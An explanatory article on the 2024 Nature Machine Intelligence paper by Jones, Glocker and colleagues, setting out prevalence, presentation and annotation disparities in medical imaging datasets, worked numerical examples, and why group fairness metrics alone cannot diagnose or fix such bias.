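# "A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging" by Jones, Glocker and colleagues (2024)

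## What is the paper, and what does it mean by a biased dataset?

*A causal perspective on dataset bias in machine learning for medical imaging* is a 2024 article in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence*. It examines how software that learns to detect disease from scans can serve some groups of patients worse than others. Jones, Glocker and four colleagues argue that bias enters a medical image dataset in three causally different ways. A disease may be more common in one subgroup than in another (a prevalence disparity), the same disease may look different in different subgroups (a presentation disparity), or annotators may label the same condition by different criteria (an annotation disparity). Each needs its own remedy, but it may be impossible to tell from the data alone which is present. Choosing a suitable fairness measure or correction method therefore requires assumptions about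 which kind of disparity is present and whether it is unfair.

Charles Jones and Ben Glocker of Imperial College London devised the article, and Jones wrote the first draft. Their co-authors were Fabio De Sousa Ribeiro of Imperial, Daniel Castro and Ozan Oktay of Microsoft, and Melissa McCradden of the Hospital for Sick Children in Canada. Glocker, a corresponding author, declared part-time employment at two medical-imaging companies, HeartFlow and Kheiron Medical Technologies. Imperial lists him as Kheiron's head of machine-learning research from 2021. Castro and Oktay declared that they worked for Microsoft, which also supported Jones's doctorate.

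Jones, Castro and colleagues first released the paper as an open preprint, *No Fair Lunch*, in July 2023. The preprint sets out the same three families of bias, and its title alludes to their claim that no single method suits every dataset. The journal version (volume 6, pages 138–146) is behind a paywall, so any wording quoted here is from the preprint.

### Where the question came from

The causal approach was older than the interest in fairness. In a companion post, *Causality in predictive analytics*, Glocker's group traced it to the summer of 2018 and to *The Book of Why*, Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's popular account of causal reasoning. The result was a classification of the ways in which medical images can differ between the laboratory and the clinic. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, named five "shifts":

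- population shift, a change in who the patients are (their ages, sexes or ethnicities, for example);
- prevalence shift, a change in how common the disease is;
- manifestation shift, a change in how the disease shows itself in the body;
- annotation shift, a change in how people label the images;
- acquisition shift, a change in scanner or imaging protocol.

All five describe a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it is later used on. In one of the paper's examples, a team trains a prostate cancer model mostly on younger men, using a high-resolution research scanner, and then deploys it on ordinary hospital machines with a different mix of ages. The age mix and the type of scanner both change, and the model may wrongly learn that image quality predicts cancer.

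A "disparity" in the 2024 article is the same sort of difference as a shift, but between subgroups of patients within a single dataset. Prevalence shift and annotation shift become prevalence disparity and annotation disparity. Manifestation shift becomes presentation disparity, which also includes some of acquisition shift, since subgroups scanned on different machines can show the same disease differently. Population shift has no direct counterpart. It leaves the relation between image and label unchanged, and Castro and colleagues considered a predictor trained before such a shift to be still valid after it, provided the training data had covered the new patients.

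A dispute over chest X-rays prompted the move from shifts to subgroups. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections, 707,626 images in all. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labelled "no finding", meaning that it detected no disease. In the Boston collection, MIMIC-CXR, this rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and those insured by Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. The opposite error, reporting disease in a patient recorded as healthy, tended to be rarer in the same groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this pattern as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, because noise alone would have raised both kinds of error.

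Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning algorithms*, replied that the experiment could not support that reading. They used the word "shift" for differences between patient subgroups, which the later paper calls "disparity". Their first objection concerned prevalence. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, "no finding" applied to 7% of White, 9% of Asian and 9% of Black women over 40, but to 15%, 14% and 21% of the same groups under 40. The 2021 study had used one threshold for everybody to turn the model's scores into yes or no answers. A sound model gives higher "no finding" scores to groups in which "no finding" really is more common, so more of their sick patients score above the shared threshold.

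Their second objection was about the test data. The 2021 study had split each collection at random, so any flaws in the training labels were also in the test labels. If doctors had systematically missed disease in one group, a model that copied their mistakes would agree with the test labels and could look fair, while a model that correctly spotted the missed disease would be marked wrong. Anyone who reads the gaps as underdiagnosis has to trust the test labels, and therefore the training labels too, but then the model can't have learned to underdiagnose from biased labels.

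Part of this second objection fits the reported results poorly. If a model looks unfair because it correctly detects disease where the label wrongly says "no finding", its apparent errors are false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found more missed disease in the under-served groups, and fewer false alarms. Two other explanations fit these results. Under-served patients in these collections may really have been healthy more often (they were often younger), or doctors may have recorded them as healthy too often and the models learned to do the same. Either would raise "no finding" scores in those groups. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had themselves warned that their labels, extracted by software from clinical reports, were not an unbiased ground truth, and Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the models were fair.

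Other papers took up the argument. A second letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias by machine learning algorithms* (2022), argued the related point in its title. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, resampled the test sets of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to even out race, age and disease prevalence; some of the gaps in error rates disappeared and some stayed. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) provided much broader evidence in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, which compared 117 chest X-ray models within each of two hospitals. No model in either hospital showed a statistically significant race difference in AUC, which measures how well a model ranks patients with a finding above patients without it.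 However, false-positive rates at the shared threshold differed significantly by race in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. This supports the suspicion about thresholds, but neither study can rule out bias in the labels, because both scored their models against the labels that came with the data.

### How a causal diagram works

The 2022 reply ended with the suggestion that such studies may need assumptions about how the data were generated. Researchers can write those assumptions down in a causal diagram. In an interview for Nature Communications' *Causality in digital medicine*, Glocker described causal language as a way to formalise what researchers know and what they assume about cause and effect in their data.

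The example diagram in the preprint's primer has four variables: age, cigarette smoking, bladder cancer and deafness. An arrow from one variable to another means that forcing the first to change would alter the distribution of the second. There is an arrow from smoking to bladder cancer because making people smoke more would produce more cancer, but no arrow back because giving someone cancer would not make them a smoker. Age has arrows to both bladder cancer and deafness. Leaving out an arrow is also an assumption, and this diagram has none between age and smoking.

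Age is a *confounder* in this diagram, a common cause of two other variables. Bladder cancer will be more common among deaf people than hearing people, because deafness and bladder cancer both become more common with age. The association disappears when comparing only people of the same age.

Bladder cancer is a *collider*, meaning that two arrows run into it, one from age and one from smoking. Age and smoking are unrelated across the whole population, but a researcher who studies only bladder cancer patients will find them associated. Young patients are more likely to be smokers than old ones, because old age can't explain their cancer. This association comes from how people were selected for the study, so it is called selection bias. It matters for medical imaging because a dataset contains only people who were scanned.

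A set of rules called d-separation extends this reasoning to diagrams of any size. The rules apply to every path between two variables, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. A path carries association unless it is blocked. A collider on the path blocks it by default, and so does holding fixed any other variable along the way. Holding fixed a collider, or something it causes, removes that collider's block. If every path is blocked, the diagram implies that the two variables are independent.

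### The no-bias criterion

Jones and colleagues start from the patient's true condition, $Z$, which nobody observes directly. The condition causes visible changes in the patient's scan. It also gives rise to the label, $Y$, such as a biopsy result or a diagnosis in the notes, and the label may be wrong. The sensitive attribute, $A$, defines patient subgroups by race, sex, age, or place of treatment.

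They then divide the image into $X_Z$, the features that the disease causes, and $X_A$, the features that reveal the subgroup. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, by Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), gives an example with skin lesions. $X_Z$ might be the pixels of the lesion and, when race is the attribute, $X_A$ might be the pigmentation of the skin. If the attribute is the hospital, $X_A$ could be marks left by a particular scanner. The division is an idealisation, because real images do not come already separated into these two sets of features.

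One more variable, $S$, records selection into the dataset. The data satisfy the no-bias criterion when

$$P(Y \mid X_Z, X_A, S) = P(Y \mid X_Z, S),$$

that is, when $Y$ is independent of $X_A$ given $X_Z$ and $S$. In words: among the patients in the dataset, once you have seen the signs of disease, knowing the subgroup does not help you guess the label. In the skin example, pigmentation must add nothing to what the lesion itself reveals.

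The simplest diagram that meets the criterion has three arrows, $Z \to X_Z$, $Z \to Y$ and $A \to X_A$, and no link between the disease side and the subgroup side. The criterion fails if $A$ is also linked to $Z$, $X_Z$ or $Y$, for a slightly different reason in each case.

If $A$ is linked to $Z$, so that the disease is more common in one subgroup, the path $X_A \leftarrow A \to Z \to Y$ opens. In a made-up example, a certain lesion is four times as likely in a patient with melanoma as in one without. A patient with that lesion has a 31% chance of melanoma if 10% of their subgroup has the disease, and a 50% chance if 20% does. The same lesion implies different risks in different subgroups, so any feature that reveals the subgroup improves the prediction. The effect shrinks as the lesion becomes more conclusive, and subgroup would add nothing if the lesion settled the diagnosis.

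If $A$ affects $X_Z$, the disease looks different in different subgroups, and the path is $X_A \leftarrow A \to X_Z \leftarrow Z \to Y$. Because $X_Z$ is a collider on this path, subgroup alone does not predict the disease. But a model has to use $X_Z$ to make its prediction, and conditioning on $X_Z$ opens the path. For example, if a pale patch means a tumour in one group and ordinary tissue in another, the patch is ambiguous unless you know the patient's group.

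If annotators apply different criteria to different subgroups, the subgroup $A$ directly affects the label $Y$, which creates the path $X_A \leftarrow A \to Y$. Two patients with the same disease and the same scan features can then receive different labels, and their subgroups help to predict which label each receives.

These links need not be directly causal. Selection can create them, as it did between age and smoking in the cancer ward. If a patient's subgroup and illness both affect whether they reach the clinic that supplies the images, then $S$ is a collider. Because the dataset includes only patients who reached the clinic, disease and subgroup become associated in it even if they are unrelated in the wider population. When selection is random, $S$ can be left out of the diagram.

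### Biased data, bad training and unfairness

Dataset bias in this sense is a property of the data, and it "would be reflected even by a 'perfect' model" that made no errors on its training set. Algorithmic bias consists of unequal errors that come from an imperfectly trained model. For example, a network may do badly on a small subgroup because it was trained on too few examples, even though the relation between scan and label is the same for everyone. Such a dataset meets the no-bias criterion, and better training could close the gap. If the dataset is biased, better training makes the model reproduce the bias more faithfully.

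That is a practical worry because of how developers usually train these systems. The standard method, empirical risk minimisation (ERM), adjusts a model to minimise its average error on the training data, and large neural networks often drive that error close to zero. If subgroup features help to predict the labels, ERM rewards their use. Jones and colleagues connect this to the frequent finding that disease models also learn to predict a patient's subgroup, which they say happens when the no-bias criterion fails. Two of them were more careful in an earlier paper, Glocker and colleagues, which pointed out that features learned for one task can serve another even when the two are unrelated. So although a network must contain racial information to use it in diagnosis, the presence of that information does not prove that the network uses it.

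A dataset can be biased without being unfair. If a disease is more common in older people, a dataset that reflects this fails the no-bias criterion when age is the sensitive attribute, but a good model should still use age. Jones and colleagues therefore separate fair causal pathways, whose information a model should use, from unfair ones, which it should ignore or counteract. As a rough guide, they suggest imagining an unbiased setting where the model will be used and considering whether the pathway would still exist there. A past labelling habit that led doctors to underdiagnose one group, and that nobody expects to continue, is unfair. They define a fair model as one that performs perfectly once the unfair pathways are gone, which makes fairness a case of the older problem of a shift between training and use. Deciding which pathways belong in the imagined setting requires medical and ethical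 knowledge that the images do not contain.

Developers more often check fairness with group fairness metrics, which compare a model's behaviour between subgroups. Equal opportunity holds when sensitivity (the share of sick patients whom the model detects) is the same in every subgroup. Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of each subgroup as sick. If 10% of one group and 20% of another have the disease, a model that never makes a mistake satisfies equal opportunity but not demographic parity.

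## What are the three kinds of bias, and what does each call for?

Each of the three disparities breaks the no-bias criterion by linking the subgroup $A$ to the disease $Z$, its visible signs $X_Z$, or the label $Y$. Jones and colleagues stated each disparity as a formal condition in their later paper on fair representation learning. A dataset has a disparity if its condition holds for at least one pair of subgroups, $a$ and $a^*$. The table lists these conditions with the preprint's remedies for unfair cases.

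| Disparity | What differs between subgroups | Suggested remedy if unfair |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | $P(Z \mid a) \neq P(Z \mid a^*)$ | Collect more data, rebalance the existing data, or train the model to ignore subgroup features |
| Presentation | $P(X_Z \mid Z, a) \neq P(X_Z \mid Z, a^*)$ | Collect or generate unbiased data; unclear whether any current method is suitable |
| Annotation | $P(Y \mid Z, a) \neq P(Y \mid Z, a^*)$ | Relabel the data consistently, or make strong assumptions about the labelling errors |

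For fair cases, every row gives the same advice. Ordinary training (ERM) is probably suitable because the pattern in the training data will still be present when the model is used. Developers may even want to give the model the patient's subgroup as an input.

Jones and colleagues illustrate each disparity with one fair and one unfair example. The examples are clinical sketches without data, so they show how a bias could arise but not how common or large it is.

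### Prevalence disparities

In the fair example, a model predicts patients' outcomes from brain MRI scans, with age as the sensitive attribute. Age is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease, which gives the path $A \to Z$, and it will still be one in any clinic that adopts the model. A model trained with ERM learns to detect signs of age in the scan and adjust its predictions accordingly, as a doctor would. Forcing the model to ignore age would discard useful information. If the scan shows age only roughly, developers can supply the patient's actual age or use decoupled classification, which fits a separate classifier to each subgroup.

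In the unfair example, a model predicts biopsy results from images of skin lesions, and the sensitive attribute is race. Only patients who reach a dermatology clinic enter the dataset, and access to clinics is unequal across races, so the link between race and disease comes from selection.

As a made-up example, suppose that 20% of people with a suspicious lesion have melanoma, whatever their race, but most melanoma patients from one group go to a hospital that contributes no images. Of 1,000 people in that group with suspicious lesions, the dataset might include 380 of the 800 whose lesions are harmless but only 20 of the 200 with melanoma. Melanoma prevalence in that group would then be 5% in the dataset instead of the true 20%.

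ERM can learn the 5% rate, since skin pigmentation helps to reveal the group. Take again a feature of the lesion that is four times as likely in the sick as in the healthy. By Bayes' rule, seeing it multiplies the odds of disease by four:

$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 4 = \frac{4}{19} \;\; (\text{a risk of } 17\%), \qquad \frac{0.20}{0.80} \times 4 = 1 \;\; (\text{a risk of } 50\%).$$

The model predicts a risk of about 17% when the true risk is 50%. If doctors order a biopsy only when the predicted risk is above 30%, they will send these patients home without one. The model is miscalibrated, meaning the risks it predicts do not match how often patients are ill.

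This is the easiest kind of unfair disparity to correct, because melanoma looks the same as before and only its rate in the data is wrong. Castro and colleagues describe a correction for the equivalent shift between training and use, which weights each training case by its label's true frequency divided by its frequency in the data. In the example, each melanoma in the under-recorded group would count $0.20/0.05 = 4$ times and each harmless lesion $0.80/0.95 \approx 0.84$ times. A model trained on the weighted cases would predict the correct 50%. Resampling has much the same effect but changes the number of cases instead of their weights. Either way, the developers need to know the true rate, perhaps from an epidemiological study.

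Jones and colleagues also suggest that the disparity may disappear with unlimited data or with targeted collection. Targeted collection is the safer option, because ten times as many images from the same clinics would still show a prevalence of 5% in the group. The new data must include the patients who were missing.

Their other suggestion is fair representation learning, which removes information about the subgroup from what the model encodes. Developers often do this by adversarial training, in which they train a second network to predict the subgroup from the first network's internal representation, and train the first to make those predictions fail. Removing the subgroup information does not restore the correct rate. If the dataset contains two groups of equal size, with recorded prevalences of 5% and 20%, a model that can't tell them apart will at best use the average, 12.5%. It then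 gives a risk of 36% for the telltale lesion in both groups. That is closer to the truth for the first group, but too low for the second, whose estimate was correct before.

Correcting the starting rate works well when only the rate has changed. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested such a correction on 30 medical image classification tasks. They varied prevalence between the development and deployment data, not between subgroups. Without the correction, calibration error generally grew as the difference in prevalence increased. The correction kept the error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25%. It needed an estimate of the new prevalence but no newly labelled images. The later journal version, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), adds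 that developers can estimate the new prevalence reliably from data.

The correction depends on the disease looking the same in both settings. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, warn that correcting for prevalence can badly damage calibration if the images have changed instead. Changes in prevalence and changes in the images can alter a model's outputs in similar ways. To tell them apart, the researchers propose estimating the new prevalence, resampling the old data to match it, and checking whether the images still differ, which would mean that something besides prevalence has changed.

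### Presentation disparities

Breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. This is the fair example, with the path $A \to X_Z$. The difference is biological and will persist, so a model should learn both appearances. However well the model is trained, the disease may still be harder to detect in one sex.

In the unfair example, doctors in different places refer patients for diagnostic ultrasound at different stages of disease because referral policies are inconsistent. The same condition then looks more advanced in one place than in another.

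Suppose that in each of two regions, 20% of the patients scanned have a tumour, and 15% of the healthy patients have a small harmless lump. In the region with early referral, 60% of tumours are still small at the scan. A small lump is therefore four times as likely in the sick as in the healthy, and a patient with one has a 50% risk of having a tumour. In the region with late referral, only 15% of tumours are still small at the scan. A small lump is equally likely in the sick and the healthy there, so the risk stays at 20%.

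A model trained with ERM can learn both rules and use the marks left by each region's scanners to select between them. If the second region then starts referring patients early, a small lump there will also carry a 50% risk, but the model will still predict 20%.

The remedies for prevalence don't fix this. Both regions had a prevalence of 20%, so every weight would equal one and reweighting would change nothing. Hiding the region from the model would make it average the two rules and report about 38% for both regions. The model needs to learn what early tumours look like in the second region, but its training data contain few examples.

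Jones and colleagues doubt that any current method can deal with unfair presentation disparities in general, "aside from simply collecting better data". Future counterfactual models might generate the missing images, for example by showing how a particular tumour would have looked had the patient been scanned earlier, but these images would be only as good as the causal assumptions behind them.

They also suspect that hidden presentation disparities explain some puzzling failures of bias-correction methods. For example, adversarial training made models worse at recognising objects in CIFAR-S, a test set of everyday photographs, some of them converted to greyscale. The training was meant to stop models relying on whether a picture was in colour. But removing colour also changes how the objects look, so a network may be unable to discard information about whether a picture is in colour without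 losing information about the objects. This conjecture fits poorly with later experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which adversarial training did best on presentation disparities.

The general pessimism may also be less justified for differences that come from equipment. Castro and colleagues thought changes in the disease itself were impossible to correct without strong assumptions, but they listed several established techniques for changes of scanner, such as aligning the images, standardising their brightness and translating them from one type of scan to another. Developers can try these when two hospitals see the same stage of disease through different machines. The ultrasound example is harder because the tumours themselves differ.

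### Annotation disparities

In the fair example, a model diagnoses osteoporosis from CT scans, and the patient's age directly affects the label ($A \to Y$). The prevalence of osteoporosis and the diseases that resemble it varies with age, so doctors may give different diagnoses to an older and a younger patient with the same signs.

Existing clinical rules work similarly. The International Society for Clinical Densitometry's *Official Positions* allow doctors to diagnose osteoporosis from a sufficiently low T-score, which compares a patient's bone density with that of women in their twenties. For men, this rule starts at age 50, and doctors cannot diagnose a younger man from bone density alone. Two men aged 49 and 51 with identical bones can therefore receive different labels.

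ERM will probably reproduce such a rule by reading the patient's age from the scan. This is useful if the hospitals that adopt the model diagnose the same way, and misleading otherwise. The example also fits poorly with the division of the image into $X_Z$ and $X_A$. Jones and colleagues name bone density as an age-related feature the model might pick up, but low bone density is also the main sign of osteoporosis.

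In the unfair example, a language model converts radiology reports into labels for chest X-rays. It was trained on more English than Spanish text and makes more mistakes on Spanish reports. The image model trained on these labels has no access to the reports, but it can detect which hospital's scanner took an image and learn how that hospital's patients are usually labelled.

Suppose the language model finds every case of disease in English reports, misses 30% in Spanish ones, and never labels a healthy patient as diseased. If patients with a certain feature have a 50% risk of disease at both hospitals, only 35% of those at the Spanish-speaking hospital will have a positive label, so the image model will learn to predict a 35% risk for them. As in the underdiagnosis dispute, test labels from the same source would hide the error.

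They could recover the true risk if they knew exactly how the labels went wrong. If the language model missed 30% of cases at random, dividing 35% by 0.7 would give 50%. But it might mostly miss mild cases, which radiologists describe in hesitant language. No single correction would then work for every patient. Jones and colleagues think that assumptions about how labels went wrong may often be too strong to justify, and suggest relabelling the data by one consistent policy.

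Label quality depends partly on the software that extracts the labels. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ran Score*, used language models to extract 21 findings from chest X-ray reports and compared the results with the majority verdict of six radiologists. Their best system, built on the open-weight model Qwen3-14B, carried over well from 300 English reports to 150 Chinese ones. But on the English reports, Qwen3-14B was right about enlarged hearts 98% of the time and GPT-3.5-turbo only 48%, although the researchers had tuned the instructions for Qwen3-14B. Two hospitals that label their reports with different software could therefore create an annotation disparity even if both write in English.

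Relabelling by hand may not remove every gap either. In *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025), language models scored 0.76 on English reports about soft-tissue tumours and 0.70 on Dutch ones. Human annotators also agreed with each other more on the English reports (0.73) than on the Dutch ones (0.68). Some of the difference may therefore come from the reports or the task, and new annotators would face the same difficulty.

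### Where the three kinds run out

Jones and colleagues do not claim that their list is complete. Each of their basic diagrams shows a single path that causes the bias, but a real dataset may have several. For example, age raises the risk of melanoma, which is a fair path, and could also affect who manages to see a dermatologist, which is an unfair one. Both paths make age useful for predicting the label, so ERM would exploit both, and a method that hid age would discard both. Jones and colleagues knew of no image-analysis method that could preserve the fair path while removing the unfair one.

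Bias might also arise when an unrecorded factor influences both the subgroup features and the signs of disease. Jones and colleagues expect this to behave much like a presentation disparity, but to be harder to detect because nobody has measured the cause. In their later paper, they add the case of an image feature that subgroup and disease both influence. Such a feature is a collider, so a model that uses it will associate subgroup with disease.

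The basic diagrams also assume that the disease determines the label directly, not through the image. This holds when the label comes from a biopsy, but not in segmentation, where an annotator traces the outline of a tumour on the scan. The order there may be $Z \to X \to Y$, from disease to image to label. To tell the two cases apart, Castro and colleagues suggest asking whether the label would have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing could change a traced outline but not a laboratory result.

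Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify, because radiologists rely on the image but may also know the patient's blood test results. The major public chest X-ray datasets use such labels, so this problem affects much of the data in the underdiagnosis dispute. If one subgroup's scanner produces poorer images, radiologists may miss more disease in that group, in which case the presentation disparity also creates an annotation disparity.

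## Why can fairness metrics alone neither diagnose nor fix the bias?

Developers calculate group fairness metrics from each patient's subgroup, recorded label and model prediction. These data don't show how the label was produced or why the subgroups differ.

Jones and colleagues base their argument on defining a fair model as one that performs perfectly once the unfair pathways are gone. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, relax this to the best possible performance, which is more realistic because no model can diagnose everybody correctly from a scan. Building such a model requires knowing which pathways exist and which of them are unfair. But several causal diagrams can fit the same dataset, and a model that is ideal under one may do harm under another. Developers who choose a metric or correction method therefore assume a diagram and make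 an ethical judgement about which pathways to keep, even if they choose by habit and state neither. Jones and colleagues call this problem "no fair lunch".

### One dataset, two explanations

In a constructed example, groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 800 have no signs of disease on their scans, 100 have mild signs and 100 have marked signs. Doctors labelled both the mild and the marked cases as diseased in group A, but only the marked cases in group B. A model trained on these data can recognise the group from the scan and reproduce every label. Measured against those labels, it has a sensitivity of 100% and no false positives in both groups.

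Perhaps mild signs mean disease in both groups and doctors overlooked it in group B, which would be an unfair annotation disparity. Or perhaps the labels are right, and mild signs are harmless in group B because some benign condition there looks the same. The disease would then look different in the two groups (a presentation disparity) and be rarer in group B (a prevalence disparity), and both disparities could be fair.

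If mild signs mean disease, group B has 200 sick patients and the model misses half of them. If the mild signs are harmless, group B has 100 sick patients and the model detects all of them.

Suppose the developers notice that the model flags 20% of group A but 10% of group B. They equalise the rates by making the model flag group B's mild cases as well.

| What the model flags in group B | If mild signs mean disease | If mild signs are harmless |
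|---|---|---|
| Marked cases only | Misses 100 of 200 sick patients | Misses nobody |
| Marked and mild cases | Finds all 200, with no false alarms | Finds all 100, with 100 false alarms among 900 healthy people |

The change corrects 100 missed diagnoses in one case and creates 100 false alarms in the other, yet the scans, labels and groups are identical in both. More data from the same doctors would repeat the pattern.

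The truth could also lie in between. If a fraction $q$ of group B's mild cases are sick, the original model's true sensitivity in that group is

$$\frac{100}{100 + 100q} = \frac{1}{1+q},$$

which falls from 100% when $q = 0$ to 50% when $q = 1$. Nothing in the dataset fixes $q$. The developers would have to look elsewhere, for example by taking biopsies from some of group B's mild cases or following those patients for several years.

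Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) had already reached a narrower version of this conclusion in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They showed that "oblivious" tests, which use only the predictions, the true outcomes and the groups, cannot distinguish certain causal structures that seem to differ in fairness. In the two-group example, a test that also uses the scans still cannot distinguish the causal structures.

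### Two families of metrics

Hardt and colleagues proposed equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity. Write $\hat{Y} = 1$ when the model flags a patient as sick. For any two subgroups $a$ and $a^*$, demographic parity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid a^*),$$

while equal opportunity requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, a^*).$$

Only equal opportunity depends on the label, $Y$. A model that reproduces every label always satisfies it, however biased the labels are. Demographic parity can rule out even a model that makes no mistakes, which is why Hardt and colleagues objected to it.

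Jones and colleagues therefore class equal opportunity as a "bias-preserving" metric and demographic parity as a "bias-transforming" one. The terms come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, which recommends bias-transforming metrics for achieving equality in practice under EU non-discrimination law. Jones and colleagues favour bias-preserving metrics if every pathway is fair, because they then expect future patients to resemble those in the training data. If some pathway is unfair, they favour bias-transforming metrics, because good performance on the training data may be misleading.

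This advice works in the two-group example. If doctors overlooked disease in group B, checking demographic parity reveals the gap between the groups. Checking equal opportunity correctly reveals no problem if the mild signs are harmless.

Demographic parity is less reliable in other cases, because it led to the right model here only because the two groups would have been equally sick. If half of group B's mild cases were sick, equal rates would still mean flagging all 100 of them, including 50 healthy people. The metric also doesn't depend on who receives the extra flags, so the developers could equalise the rates by flagging 100 people in group B who have no signs at all. They could also stop flagging group A's mild cases, which would miss 100 sick patients. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) warn in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that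 many popular fairness methods close gaps in this second way, by making the better-served group worse off, which is known as levelling down.

Even when all pathways are fair, the best possible model often violates equal opportunity. Suppose that 10% of younger patients and 20% of older patients at a clinic have melanoma, and that a certain kind of lesion appears in 80% of people with melanoma and 20% of people without it. As in the earlier calculation, a younger patient with the lesion has a 31% risk of melanoma, and an older patient with it has a 50% risk. If doctors order a biopsy whenever the risk is above 40%, they will catch 80% of the melanomas in older patients and none in younger ones, although every risk estimate is correct.

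Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, show that this is a general problem. They considered the best possible predictive model under each of six causal structures. When the model received the patient's subgroup as an input, none of the six structures guaranteed equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates across subgroups. Without that input, only one structure guaranteed both, the one in which subgroups differ only in prevalence.

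In all six cases, when the model was given the subgroup, a given risk score corresponded to the same risk in every subgroup. Calibration within each subgroup is therefore a better check than equal opportunity when every pathway is fair, although Pfohl and colleagues caution that a poor model can pass it too. Their analysis assumes accurate labels and representative data. They conclude that if selection has distorted the data, comparisons between subgroups may be invalid without explicit assumptions about how it did so. This supports the central claim of Jones and colleagues.

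Jones and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say a disease that looks different across subgroups may be harder to detect in one of them, so performance gaps mean little by themselves. Ferrante and Echeveste cite chest X-rays, where breast tissue can obscure the lungs. Even a model trained only on women detected some conditions less well in women than in men, although later experiments attributed such gaps to the datasets rather than to anatomy. Sometimes the metric itself creates a gap. The Dice coefficient, which measures how well a model's outline of an organ overlaps with the correct one, penalises missed pixels more in small organs. A model may therefore score lower on children than on adults even if it traces their organs equally well.

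### The three-step framework

Jones and colleagues propose that researchers reason about a dataset in three steps:

1. Identify the mechanism. Which of the three disparities does the dataset contain?
2. Judge the pathway. Will the disparity persist where the model is used? Does a known biological mechanism cause it? Would a medical ethicist consider it appropriate to use the sensitive information?
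3. Choose metrics and a remedy that make use of fair pathways and discount unfair ones.

For a fair disparity of any kind, the recommended third step is to use ordinary training and bias-preserving metrics. For unfair disparities, the remedies described earlier apply, and the framework's advice on metrics is to maximise performance within each subgroup while monitoring bias-transforming metrics. This advice on metrics suits prevalence disparities best. For presentation disparities, the warning about performance gaps applies. For annotation disparities, the test labels are also unreliable, so relabelling may have to come first.

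The first step depends on knowing how hospitals collected their data. Jones and colleagues call for datasets to come with more of this information, and the STANDING Together recommendations describe what it should include. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), including Glocker and McCradden, drew up these 29 recommendations with input from more than 350 people in 58 countries and published them in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*.

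Several of the recommendations closely match the causal mechanisms. Dataset curators should explain how they sampled patients and whom the process may have excluded, which helps reveal prevalence disparities caused by selection. They should report differences in equipment or measurement between groups, which can cause presentation disparities. They should also record who or what produced the labels and point out any at high risk of bias.

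Alderman and colleagues give an example of why such records matter. If one ethnic group has fewer scans than others, the cause may be poor access to care, different practices at nearby hospitals, or doctors' use of a risk calculator that takes ethnicity into account. The number of scans alone doesn't show which. For groups A and B, records might reveal that group B's annotators were told to ignore mild signs, but they wouldn't show whether those signs were harmless. Alderman and colleagues neither endorse nor advise against fairness methods, because researchers are still investigating whether the methods are valid.

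In the second step, the three ethical questions can have conflicting answers. Unequal access to dermatology clinics may well continue after a hospital adopts a model. If the only test were whether the inequality persists, the resulting disparity would count as fair, and ordinary training would reproduce it. The rough guide mentioned earlier, which the preprint calls "simplistic", avoids this by using a hypothetical *unbiased* setting, but somebody must first decide what that setting would be like.

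Asking about biology identifies unequal access as a problem, but used alone it would also rule out differences that a model should take into account. For example, a group may have more lung disease because its members live with dirtier air. The cause is social and arguably unjust, but these patients really are ill more often, and a model that ignored this would underestimate their risk. Many of the hard cases therefore depend on the third question, which only refers them to an ethicist. Expert advice may not produce a single answer either, since *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) points out that even the experts who help to draw a causal diagram may disagree.

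### How far the argument reaches

The phrase "no fair lunch" plays on the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem is roughly that no optimisation method beats any other on average across all possible problems. Jones and colleagues cite it for the claim that no model can be perfect in every setting where someone might use it.

The argument hardly depends on the theorem, since hospitals do not face all possible problems. The two-group example is enough, because a model must either flag group B's mild cases or not, and each choice is wrong under one of the two explanations. The argument does depend on both explanations being medically plausible. Jones and colleagues are right that somebody can always construct a rival diagram, but a doctor may be able to reject it immediately as implausible.

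Jones and colleagues concede that a standard toolbox of metrics and methods might work in fields where datasets share a causal structure and the sources of bias are clear. They cite the statistical tests in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022). These tests check whether a variable, such as the diagnosis, still differs between two sites after adjusting for its assumed causes, such as age and sex.

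Schrouff and colleagues trained a model to recognise skin conditions in American patients and then tried it on patients in Colombia. The largest accuracy gap between age groups grew from about 1 percentage point to 13. Their tests indicated that the patients' ages, the mix of conditions and the images all differed between the two datasets.

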